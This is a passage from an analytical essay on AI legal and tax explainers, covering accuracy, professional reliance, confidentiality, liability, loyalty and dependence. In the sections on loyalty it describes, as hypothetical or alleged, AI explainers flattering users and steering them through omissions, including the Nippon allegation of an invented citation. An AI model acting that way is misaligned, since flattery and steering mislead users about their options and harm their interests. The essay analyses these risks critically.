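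More complete answers may be harder to use because they are longer. In Vals AI's test, the three most accurate models averaged between 2,366 and 2,757 words per answer, while the experts' reference answers averaged 601. GPT-6 Astra averaged 956 words but met every requirement on only 20.7% of questions, apparently because it left things out. The experts wrote short answers that were complete, so developers can probably get models to do the same. Until they do, a parent may have to choose between a shorter answer that omits a condition and a longer one that mentions it several pages in.

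Better models can also get more facts out of people by asking better questions. They cannot help someone who never asks, and they can only partly make up for a user who confidently gives a wrong figure. They also cannot make a vague rule precise. No model correctly answered one Colombian question about when criminal law begins to protect life, a point on which legal scholars disagree. With a standard such as "reasonable" travelling time, even the best possible explainer can only give an estimate and label it as one.

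People may find it harder to calibrate their trust as accuracy improves. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, a family that checks 20 at random has a one-in-five chance of finding an error, and may reasonably stop checking. The remaining errors will also affect some families more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 made errors on the deduction for medical and dental expenses 5.2 times as often as average, so a family with large medical bills has more reason to be cautious than its neighbours. The family could take extra care without understanding the deduction if the developer published error rates by topic and the explainer displayed a warning when the topic came up. Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical chatbots with a wide range of real users before release, and the same kind of test would show whether families notice such a warning and get a second opinion.

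## Reliance on lawyers and tax advisers, and whether AI explainers meet the same conditions

Homebuyers sign contracts because a lawyer has approved them, and shopkeepers file tax returns that an accountant has prepared. People don't usually think these homebuyers and shopkeepers have lost control of their lives, and a defender of AI explainers could argue that the same is true of a family that relies on an AI assistant. Whether that is right depends on what makes it reasonable to rely on the lawyer or the accountant.

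### What makes reliance acceptable

Suppose the parent in the earlier example asks a lawyer how many extra hours to work. The lawyer has to pursue the family's interests within the law, so the advice still depends on the family's own goals. An adviser paid by the benefits office might instead recommend the hours that cost the office least. The lawyer also has to keep what the family says confidential. The parent needs this confidentiality to plan, because comparing options means describing things that may never happen, such as a separation, and may mean admitting that last year's form was wrong.

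The family cannot judge whether the lawyer knows benefit law, so it depends on examiners and a licensing body to have checked. The family can sue if careless advice costs it money, which gives the lawyer a reason to take care. It can also consult another, independent lawyer. The authorities will sometimes treat the family more leniently if it followed a qualified adviser in good faith.

Most people see a lawyer only a few times in their lives. They shop, work and bring up children under rules they already know well enough, so they can accept a lawyer's word about a will without giving up much control over how they live.

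### Advisers who fall short

Many human advisers do not meet these conditions. In February 2014, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as customers at 19 randomly chosen tax preparers. ABC News' *GAO Goes Undercover to Expose Faulty Tax Preparers* (2014) reports that only two calculated the correct refund. The other refunds ranged from $52 too little to $3,718 too much. Twelve preparers left out income not shown on an employer's wage form, such as tips, and three out of ten claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit for a child who did not qualify.

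GAO cautions in *Paid Tax Return Preparers* that these visits do not represent preparers in general, but 19 earlier visits to commercial chains produced no better results. Two refunds were correct in those visits too, and both of those returns still contained errors, according to Associated Press' *Audit Finds Problems in Most Tax Returns Done by Chain Preparers* (2006). IRS officials told GAO that many of the preparers would have faced penalties for negligence or reckless disregard of the rules if the returns had been real, according to GAO's page on the 2006 visits, also titled *Paid Tax Return Preparers*.

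Omitting tips and claiming an extra child both raise the refund. A customer may therefore leave the shop pleased and learn about the mistake only when the IRS asks for the money back.

Data from a larger sample point the same way. Pew Charitable Trusts' *GAO Paid Tax Preparers More Likely to Err Than You* (2014) cites IRS data for 2006 to 2009, in which 60% of returns by paid preparers contained errors, compared with 50% of those that people prepared themselves. People with complicated finances are more likely to pay for help, so the gap does not prove that preparers cause more errors.

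Nobody had checked the competence of most of these preparers. In 2014, 55% of paid preparers were "unenrolled", meaning that the IRS generally did not regulate them. The IRS began requiring tests and training in 2010, but the courts ruled that it lacked the authority. While the tests were required, 26% of unenrolled preparers failed a test of basic competence, according to Blank and Osofsky, in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (2022).

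Few taxpayers have a lawyer. Blank and Osofsky report that about 56% of American taxpayers use a paid preparer, 40% use software and 4% use neither. Tax lawyers make up about 29,000 of the 662,000 or so paid preparers, and typically charge $200 to $400 an hour. For most families, the realistic alternative to an AI explainer is an unlicensed preparer or software. The best AI models did considerably better on TaxLab's invented returns than the preparers GAO tested did on theirs, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

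Blank and Osofsky's main concern is that people with better advisers also get better protection when the advice is wrong. Statutes, regulations and court decisions bind the IRS, but its plain-language guidance does not. This makes no difference on easy questions. For example, a childless couple with $30,000 of income in 2020 could correctly learn from the IRS website, for free, that they had to file a return.

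Where the law is doubtful, people who follow the guidance may give up money they could have kept. In 2020, the IRS told families to return pandemic payments made to relatives who had died before receiving them. Several commentators and some senior IRS employees questioned whether the law required this. Families who relied only on the IRS website would have returned payments that, with a lawyer's help, they could have considered keeping.

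When the guidance is too generous, as in the earlier MBA example, people who trust it still owe the tax and may owe a penalty. They generally can't use the guidance to show they had a reasonable basis for their claim, which is a defence against some common penalties. A wealthy taxpayer can buy a written opinion from a law firm that may protect against penalties even if the opinion is wrong.

### When reliance excuses a mistake

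American courts have worked out when a taxpayer may blame an adviser. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor relied on his lawyer to file an estate tax return, and the lawyer filed it late. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because it takes no special training to find out a deadline and meet it. But the Court distinguished this from relying on an adviser about what the law requires, because most taxpayers cannot spot an error in such advice, and there would be little point in consulting an expert if they had to monitor the expert or get a second opinion.

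Under *Boyle*, people may therefore defer to an adviser on questions that ordinary people can't answer, but not on duties they can manage themselves. If lawmakers replaced simple duties with complex ones, people would need advisers for more of what they have to do, and would depend more on how the law treats people who rely on them.

The Tax Court set out the usual test in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000). Taxpayers have to show that their adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance, that they gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that they relied on the adviser's judgment in good faith. Reliance may be unreasonable if the adviser is promoting the scheme in question or has another conflict of interest that the taxpayer should have noticed.

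An AI explainer would probably fail the first condition because it is not a professional, however well it performs on tests. Users would also struggle to show that they had supplied the necessary information. A family that never mentioned a holiday payment has not met this requirement, even if it did not know the payment mattered.

Courts have shown little sympathy for people who blame tax software. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court observed that such software is only as good as the information its user enters. But in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), it excused a man who had tried to use his program properly and made an isolated data-entry mistake. Both decisions depended on what the user did, so they offer little guidance on a chatbot that receives the right facts and misstates the law.

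The source of wrong tax advice can affect how much a taxpayer owes. Suppose two taxpayers get the same wrong advice and each underpay by $5,000. One relied on a qualified accountant, meets the *Neonatology* test and owes $5,000 plus interest. The other relied on an AI explainer and owes $6,000 plus interest if the standard 20% penalty applies and no defence succeeds. More accurate explainers would make such cases rarer but wouldn't change how the law treats them.

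### Confidentiality

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read reports that a defendant had written with an AI explainer, Claude, on how he might defend himself (Rakoff, 2026). The defendant, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, wrote the reports after learning that he was the target of an investigation, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents from his home.

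Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff held that it did not cover the documents because Claude is not a lawyer. He added that the executive could not have expected confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed, train its models on it and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. He also found that the executive had not used Claude to get legal advice in the relevant sense, because his lawyers had not told him to use it and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Even information from his lawyers lost its protection once he typed it into Claude.

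Rakoff ties privilege to the other conditions of acceptable reliance. He writes that privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with "a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline". (A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put another person's interests first.) If he is right, explainers lack confidentiality partly because nobody has imposed a duty of loyalty or professional discipline on them.

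Other courts have protected some AI chats under the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) counts four such decisions by American trial courts. Most of these cases involved either self-represented people or a state rule that expressly protects a party's own material. In one, a judge refused to let a company look into an opponent's use of ChatGPT, reasoning that such programs are "tools, not persons".

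Work-product protection helps people who are contesting a decision but not people who are planning. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) points out that it covers only material prepared for current or expected litigation. It doesn't protect someone who asks an AI tool to explain a contract or sort papers for a tax question. Suppose the parent asks an explainer in March whether a holiday payment counts as earnings, then leaves it off the form in April. If the benefits office later alleges fraud, it could try to use the chat as evidence that the parent knew there was a problem. A parent who expects this may not ask, and will then plan with less idea of the consequences.

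Curl and Kshirsagar accept Rakoff's result, noting that neither a Google search nor a talk with a knowledgeable friend would have been privileged. But they reject his reliance on Anthropic's terms, because many cloud services have similar ones and courts do not usually treat a document as public just because a lawyer stored it online. They also worry about clients with little money. Someone who can afford a human interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour, or a forensic accountant at $300 to $500, can bring that person into talks with a lawyer and keep the privilege. Under Rakoff's reasoning, someone who uses an AI translator or asks a chatbot to organise their records might lose it.

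The comparison with a friend also understates the risk, because people tell a chatbot far more than they tell a friend, and friends do not keep a transcript.

Providers also don't seem to owe users a general duty of confidentiality. A federal court in California dismissed a claim by a woman who said that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in ChatGPT. According to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, she had shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. Legal 500's *Is Legal Advice Developed By Or With An AI System Legally Privileged?* (2026) explains that in England, advice an AI system gives directly to a non-lawyer is not privileged either. It also cites a remark by Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, that almost everyone with a legal problem now asks AI before consulting a lawyer. If he is right, many clients describe their problem without legal protection before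 they reach a lawyer who can keep it confidential.

Providers can solve part of this by not training on users' conversations and by deleting them quickly. Business accounts often include such terms. Gunderson Dettmer warns, though, that these terms only support a claim to confidentiality and do not create privilege. A legislature or the higher courts would have to create it.

### Licences and liability

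In the United States, state laws against the unauthorised practice of law set most of the rules about who may give legal advice. In 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court described their purpose as protecting people from the mistakes and ignorance of "pretenders". *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes one of the first cases to test whether these laws apply to a chatbot.

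A year after Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim, she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. The insurer, Nippon Life, alleges that she then uploaded her correspondence with him to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and that ChatGPT's answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and, according to Nippon, used the chatbot to produce more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, which contained an invented citation. Nippon is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. The case was still pending in October 2026.

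Kalish thinks a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice. It adds that ChatGPT predicts text and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require. Nippon answers that OpenAI is responsible for its tool. If Nippon wins, the money will go to the insurer, and Dela Torre, who lost her lawyers, will get nothing from the case.

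In suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it argued that it should not have the duty psychotherapists have to warn the authorities about threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Each argument may be sound on the facts of its case, but if courts decided generally that an AI explainer was neither a product nor a professional, people who followed its bad advice would lose the two most obvious ways to get compensation.

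Some users' families are testing this in lawsuits over medical advice. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports a suit by parents who say that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure drug.

A bill in New York, S7263, would create a clearer remedy. According to the law firm Dechert, it would bar chatbots from giving advice that the state reserves for licensed professionals and let people sue for any resulting harm. Telling users that they are talking to an AI would not protect the company from liability. The bill had reached the Senate floor in March 2026 but still needed to pass both houses. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that a chatbot posing as a lawyer is a real danger, but argues that the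 bill is so vague that courts would have to guess what information chatbots may lawfully give.

The effect on users depends on whether companies respond by making their explainers more careful or by having them refuse legal questions and refer everyone to a lawyer. In the second case, people who can't afford a lawyer would have no advice and nobody to sue. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) counts unauthorised-practice rules among the main obstacles between better AI and cheaper legal help. In 2023, the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI coach a defendant through a traffic hearing by earpiece, and its chief executive said that several state bars had threatened to report him.

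The law professors Avery, Abril and del Riego (2024, reprinted in New York State Courts' *Let's Talk AI and A2J*) propose that bar associations keep control over who may call themselves a lawyer, while AI companies and other non-lawyers could provide all but a narrow set of legal services. People would then know that an explainer was not a lawyer, but they would still need another way to judge whether it was any good.

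A licence is indirect evidence of competence, because an examiner tests a lawyer once, on a sample of questions, and the lawyer may then practise for forty years. With an AI explainer, an examiner can ask thousands of questions before each new version is released and publish the results by topic. Competence may be the condition that explainers can meet most easily, and they could meet it better than people do, but so far hardly anyone requires them to.

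### Whose interests the explainer serves

An explainer can be accurate and still disloyal. One that earns a fee from a private nursery might correctly tell the parent that ten extra hours would end the childcare subsidy, but not that seven would keep it. It might then list nurseries near the workplace, with the paying one at the top. Checking each statement separately would not reveal the problem, because every statement is true. The parent couldn't notice the omission without already knowing about the seven-hour option.

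Human advisers have conflicts of interest too. A lawyer who charges by the hour gains from a long case, and a preparer who inflates refunds may win customers. But the damage from a lawyer's bias is often limited, because the duty of loyalty gives a client grounds for complaint and the lawyer's other clients have different cases. A provider that changes its explainer's recommendations can affect millions of users on the same day.

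Tax software shows how a conflict of interest can arise without advertising or bad faith. Blank and Osofsky report that TurboTax's advice is often identical to IRS statements, including ones that depart from the formal law. Following the IRS makes an audit less likely. Some software firms also promise audited users access to trained tax professionals and a refund of the purchase price, which gives the firms a further reason not to contradict the IRS.

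Suppose, using invented figures, that a deduction would save a taxpayer $400 in tax, and that the IRS disputes it but a lawyer would consider it reasonable. Claiming it creates a 5% chance of an audit, in which the claim would fail half the time. The taxpayer has a 2.5% chance of having to give the $400 back, so claiming is worth $390 on average, ignoring penalties and the taxpayer's time. If each audit costs the tax software firm $200, the claim costs the firm $10 on average and earns it nothing. The firm therefore saves $10 on average if its program leaves the deduction out, while the taxpayer loses $390. A cautious taxpayer might still prefer to avoid the audit, but a loyal adviser would let the taxpayer decide.

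An interest in pleasing the user can also compete with loyalty. According to Nippon, ChatGPT told Dela Torre what she apparently wanted to hear about a lawyer who had given her unwelcome advice. A loyal lawyer sometimes has to tell a client that a case is hopeless. A company that trains its explainer on users' immediate reactions has some reason to avoid giving such bad news, since users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave above-average ratings to the conversations most likely to disempower them.

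### When the rule-maker and the explainer are the same

Independence is harder to secure than loyalty because it can disappear without anyone intending it. According to Blank and Osofsky, software firms and the writers of popular tax guides already repeat the IRS's reading of the law, many preparers learn tax from IRS publications, and the examination for "enrolled agents", who may represent taxpayers before the IRS, contains questions based on those publications. A taxpayer who consults a website, a program and a preparer may therefore get the IRS's opinion from all three.

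AI could take this further if a benefits office used a model to draft its rules and decide claims, and the family's explainer ran on the same model. In a hypothetical case, the office sends out 1,000 repayment demands, 100 of them wrong, and two explainers each judge 90% of the demands correctly. One makes its mistakes independently of the office, while the other runs on the office's model and repeats most of the office's errors.

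| Explainer | Wrong demands it disputes | Correct demands it disputes | Chance that a demand it accepts is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 1.2% |
| Same model as the office | 10 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 9.2% |

Each explainer makes 100 mistakes, so an accuracy test would rank them equal. But when the independent one accepts a demand, the family can be fairly sure that it owes the money. When the other accepts a demand, the family has learned almost nothing, because the chance that the demand is wrong is still about one in ten. Using explainers from separate companies would not guarantee independence, since the models in the Colombian law test usually chose the same wrong option when they erred.

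An explainer that uses the same model as the office can be better for planning. A parent deciding how many hours to work needs to predict what the office will do, and this explainer will predict that very well, including the office's mistakes. An independent explainer may be right that a holiday payment does not count as earnings, but the family may lose its subsidy for months while proving it. Ideally, the parent would learn both how the office will treat the payment and whether the law supports that treatment.

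People also need an independent source to judge whether a rule is good. If the office's own model explains why the childcare limit exists, it may give the office's reasons and leave out the arguments against them. If one system writes the law, applies it and explains it to everyone, people could still plan well but have no help in objecting.

### Duties, second opinions and audits

Legislators could hold the companies that provide AI explainers to the duty that lawyers already have. The duty would have to fall on the companies, since punishing software makes little sense. They would have to keep users' information secret, refuse payment for steering users, disclose any stake of their own, and pay for harm caused by a breach. This duty would also weaken Rakoff's reason for denying privilege, though he doubts that a person and a platform could have the necessary relationship.

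The nursery example shows the limit of such a duty. Users who do not know what the explainer left out will not sue, so somebody else has to look for breaches. GAO sent investigators to 19 shops, but an auditor could submit thousands of invented families' cases to an explainer in an afternoon, changing one detail at a time to see whether the recommended hours shift when a nursery starts paying. This would detect steering that no single user could see. Auditors would need to repeat the tests after each update and disguise them so that the provider could not treat them differently from real requests.

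A family can get a second opinion on the same facts from another AI explainer for pennies, whereas a second lawyer might cost several hundred dollars. As the table shows, the value of that opinion depends on whether the second explainer makes different mistakes from the first, and families can't find this out for themselves. A regulator could publish how often pairs of explainers share errors, or require public bodies to use a different model from the ones people commonly consult. *Boyle* suggests that the state should not make people seek second opinions before it excuses them.

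Protecting people who rely on an explainer in good faith would require a change in the law. Blank and Osofsky consider both making the IRS's informal guidance binding and widening the defences against penalties. A legislature could apply either idea to explainers, by requiring an office to honour what its explainer told someone who entered the right facts, or by waiving penalties for anyone who followed a certified independent explainer. Both would shift the cost of errors from families to the public. An office bound by its explainer's answers might also make those answers too guarded to be useful.

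Experience with tax preparers gives some reason to doubt that legislators will act soon. GAO recommended that Congress let the IRS set professional standards for all paid preparers. In a later report, GAO still described the IRS's authority over them as limited, according to TheTaxBook's *GAO Report on Paid Tax Return Preparers*.

### Imperfect help or none

Waiting for these reforms harms people who have no adviser, and Bibas (2025), in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, argues that they should not have to wait. Bibas, a federal appeals judge, thinks that the American bar has held out for the best help at the expense of help that is good enough. It has called for free lawyers for decades, but the courts have refused to recognise a general right to one in civil cases. He points out that nobody limits food to organic produce or medical care to leading hospitals, and that patients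 see nurse practitioners and midwives. He thinks AI was probably already better at legal work in 2025 than people representing themselves, and would certainly become so.

Bibas also doubts that the present rules protect clients much. Authorities seldom suspend or disbar inept lawyers, so he thinks licensing is better suited to protecting lawyers from competition than to protecting poor clients. He would keep human lawyers closely involved where clients need emotional support and moral counsel, as in serious criminal cases and perhaps divorce and custody. He acknowledges that rich firms will have better AI than the public, but thinks some help is better than none.

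This is a strong case for letting people use explainers now, but it assumes that they would otherwise have no help. Dela Torre had a lawyer, and if Nippon's account is correct, ChatGPT's answer replaced better advice. Bad help can also cost other people money, as when Nippon had to deal with the filings. Curl and colleagues expect similar costs even when the help is good, because if AI makes legal work cheaper for both sides in a lawsuit, each may do more of it.

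Bibas wants simpler procedures as well as AI, and notes that much of what lawyers add comes from knowing how to get through complicated ones. He cites a small-claims system in a California county that handled about 5,000 cases a year in one courtroom, with an average of 57 days from complaint to trial. People could use such a court with or without an AI explainer.

One condition of ordinary reliance on advisers is that people seldom need them, and better advice does not change how often they do. Suppose someone consults a lawyer five times in their life, with a 2% chance of seriously bad advice each time. The chance of getting such advice at least once is about 10%. If complex rules reach into everyday decisions, the same person might consult an explainer 500 times. Even if each answer is twenty times as reliable, with a 0.1% chance of serious error, the chance of at least one serious error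 is about 39%. Many of those decisions would matter less than a will or a house purchase, but the person would also have to wait for the explainer's answer 500 times before they could act with confidence.

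## Dependence on the explainer

Someone who consults an explainer hundreds of times comes to depend on it, in that they would be less able to foresee the consequences of their choices without it. How much this matters depends on how much foresight they would lose, how long they would take to recover it, and who decides whether they lose the explainer.

Dependence on an explainer need not reduce people's agency while the explainer works. A parent who can ask how much seven, ten or fifteen extra hours of work would bring in can foresee more than a parent with nobody to ask. Dependence harms agency if the explainer stops working and leaves people less prepared than they would have been without it, or if whoever controls it gains power over its users' choices.

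### Convenience, practical need and necessity

People may depend on an explainer for convenience when they could manage without it. A parent who could work out their tax and benefits by hand may use an explainer to save an evening. If it fails, the parent has to spend the evening doing the calculation.

People with a practical need for an explainer could learn the rules themselves, but at a cost. Suppose the benefit regulations take 200 hours to learn. At $20 an hour, a parent would give up $4,000 of pay to learn them, more than the $3,640 a year that the family keeps from seven extra hours of work a week. The parent sensibly doesn't learn them, but a caseworker who handles such claims every day already knows them and can help.

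If no human could learn the rules, however hard they tried, then no one, including the caseworker, could take the explainer's place.

Present law mostly creates a practical need for explainers. Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows all the regulations, but somebody usually knows each part, so a family with three problems can see three specialists.

The proposal to let rules be as complex as their subject requires would make the explainer necessary. At present, lawmakers have to keep each rule simple enough for the officials, lawyers and judges who apply it to understand. If software applied and explained the rules, lawmakers could make the childcare subsidy depend on 3,000 facts about each family, with exceptions to match. The explainer would become necessary once no caseworker could tell which facts matter, or roughly how a change would affect the family. Difficult arithmetic alone would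 not make it necessary, since a caseworker can understand what a formula does and leave the calculation to a computer. Constant revision could have the same effect as complexity, because a specialist who can absorb 100 changes a month will never catch up with a legislature that makes 150.

A defender could avoid making explainers necessary by allowing only rules that some specialist could learn. Explainers would still be useful for giving every family cheap access to what the specialist knows. But this brings back a limit on complexity, set by what specialists can learn, so the defender could no longer claim that rules may be as complex as they need to be.

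The explainer could also become necessary without any change in the law. If caseworkers asked it instead of learning the regulations, in time there might be nobody ready to take over from it. People could still learn the regulations, but if training a caseworker took two years, a family would have to wait two years for help.

### Letting something else do the understanding

In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant criticizes tutelage, the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. He writes that it is comfortable to have "a book which understands for me", a pastor to act as one's conscience and a physician to choose one's diet. He blames laziness and cowardice, but also the guardians who warn people that walking alone is dangerous, when a few falls would teach them how. He argues that people who have never been allowed to use their own understanding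 become truly unable to do so.

Kant blames people for depending on another's guidance only if they lack the resolve to think for themselves, not if they lack the ability to reason. His complaint therefore applies best to people who use an explainer for convenience, such as a parent who could do the sum but never does. It is too harsh on a parent who declines to spend 200 hours studying regulations, and it does not apply at all to people who use an explainer out of necessity, because no amount of resolve would let them learn the rules.

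Another of Kant's arguments applies better to necessity. He imagines a council of clergymen who swear to bind later generations to an unchangeable creed. Kant calls such a contract void, because no generation may put the next in a position where it cannot extend its knowledge or correct its errors. A legislature that enacted rules beyond human understanding might leave its successors in a similar position, since they would have to ask a machine to explain the rules before they could improve them. Unlike the generations bound by the creed, they could repeal everything, but that would be reckless if millions of people had made plans around the rules.

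Yudkowsky is more concerned with motivation. In *Free to Optimize*, he worries about help that seems so reliable that it "takes off the psychological pressure to use your own strength". He considers having the helper pretend to be less reliable, which he thinks a superintelligence might manage, but rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He is also reluctant to alter people so that they keep trying when they know help will come.

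The same reasoning rules out an explainer that exaggerates its error rate to keep families alert, because it would deceive them and they would no longer know how far to trust it. Yudkowsky's worry also matters most when effort would achieve something. A little pressure might do people good if they could learn the childcare rules in an afternoon, but it would only make them anxious if the rules were too complex for anyone to learn.

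### Power that its holder never uses

The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit argues that dependence can make people unfree even if nothing ever goes wrong. According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), anyone with the power to interfere in a person's choice more or less at will dominates that choice. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak at election time. The worker can say whatever they like, but only with the employer's permission.

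The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds to the older example of a slave with a kindly master by describing a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and so is left alone more often. He is better off, but republicans deny that he is any freer. Users who learn which questions get good answers from an explainer may be in a similar position if its provider can change the answers whenever it likes.

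A provider could interfere in several of the ways Pettit lists. In the earlier nursery example, the provider misrepresented the parent's choice by leaving out the seven-hour option. It could also attach a cost to a choice by charging for advice about it. On Pettit's view, a provider that is free to do these things dominates its users even if it is always honest and generous. The family still depends on the company's goodwill, which could change with new owners or a new business plan.

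Not all dependence is domination. A power cut dominates no one, because it has no will and Pettit requires that those who dominate know they have the power to interfere. His test is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer because of the other's power to interfere. Passing it doesn't require complete protection against others. Laws can provide enough, and sometimes social norms or concern for reputation can too. A family with several independent explainers and an enforceable right to loyal advice might well pass this test.

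Republican political theorists want to make the master less of a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this can happen only by curbing his arbitrary power or his subjects' dependency on him. Duties of loyalty and outside audits would curb the power of an explainer's provider. Reducing dependency is harder if no human can learn the rules, because a family that leaves one explainer has to go to another.

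### The eater who cannot farm

The strongest reply to this worry about dependence is that modern life rests on a division of labour. People who cannot grow their own food eat every day, and nobody thinks this makes them unfree. Hardwig's defence of deference to experts makes the same point about knowledge. Pettit would agree about food, since he distinguishes being independent of another person's will from being self-sufficient. Someone who can buy bread from fifty bakers does not depend on the will of any one of them.

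A defender can extend the reply to cases where people cannot do without the explainer. No human could do the calculations behind a modern weather forecast by hand, yet a sailor who relies on one has more control over the voyage. The defender can argue that if needing the forecast does not make the sailor unfree, needing the explainer does not make the parent unfree either.

Unlike the parent, the sailor soon finds out whether the advice was right. A sailor without a forecast can also look at the sky or stay in port. If the rules on work, rent and childcare were all beyond human understanding, a family might have no safe choice, because even turning down a job has consequences under the rules. The rules also differ from the weather because lawmakers choose how complex they are. Lawmakers therefore owe people a justification for making rules impossible to learn, and some lawmakers may gain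 from doing so.

Relying on an explainer differs from relying on farmers for food in two other ways. If all the farmers stopped work, other people could take over, badly at first, because humans know how to farm, but nobody could take over from an explainer of rules too complex to learn. An explainer also tells its users which plans are available to them, which farmers don't do.

The comparison holds well for a tax bill that several programs can calculate and an accountant can check. It is weakest when people need the explainer to learn their options, no human can check its answers, and they have no acceptable way to do without it.

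### What happens to people's own skills

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on losing an AI assistant. Nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Others used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers. It gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). A control group had only its usual materials.

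Students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most GPT Base students asked for the answer, which was correct only 51% of the time. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, but students who copied its answers would still miss the practice.

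In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 software developers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python programming library that none of them had used. One group had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the total, although the paper gives 17%. It finished the tasks only slightly faster, and the difference was not statistically significant.

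The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, which is the skill people would need to check an explainer. The developers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone, so Kant's remark about learning from falls may apply here. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
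| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, also points out that the quiz came straight after the task and may not predict long-term skill. A later study of 55 programming students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), tested them again after 48 hours. Of the students who had used AI, 41% could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the students who had worked without it. The students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

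Dependence on AI may keep students and novices from gaining a skill, and it could also lead experts to lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect polyps. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

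The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme at about the same time, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points in earlier trials, yet doctors using it in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, so those patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

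None of these studies involved legal rules. Most people have never practised reading benefit regulations, so they have little skill to lose, and the results are almost no evidence about rules that nobody could learn. They are more relevant to rules that people can still learn. A parent who asks only for answers may never understand the rules well enough to ask good questions. Caseworkers, tribunal judges and legal aid lawyers may resemble the endoscopists in having skills to lose. If those skills decline, families lose the people who could check the explainer or replace it.

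### When the explainer fails, disappears or becomes too expensive

An AI explainer can fail for everyone at once, whereas a human adviser who falls ill leaves a few dozen clients without help for a while. Suppose a town has 50 benefit advisers, who can each see eight households a day, and the explainer fails in a week when 5,000 households have a decision to make. If the advisers know the rules, they need twelve and a half working days to see everyone, and many households will miss a deadline. If the advisers also rely on the explainer, they can't help anyone.

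Permanent withdrawal of an explainer does more damage because people remain bound by commitments they made while relying on it. A parent might sign a two-year contract only because they expect to check with the explainer each spring whether the childcare limit has changed. If the provider closes the service or stops answering legal questions after six months, the parent still has the contract but can no longer tell what it will cost the family.

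The provider might also keep the service running and raise its price. Suppose good advice is worth $2,000 a year to a family.

| Kind of dependence | What the family does without the explainer | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Works out the rules itself, using time it values at $100 | $100 |
| Practical need | Pays an equally good human adviser | $600 |
| Necessity | Guesses, or avoids any change | Up to $2,000 |

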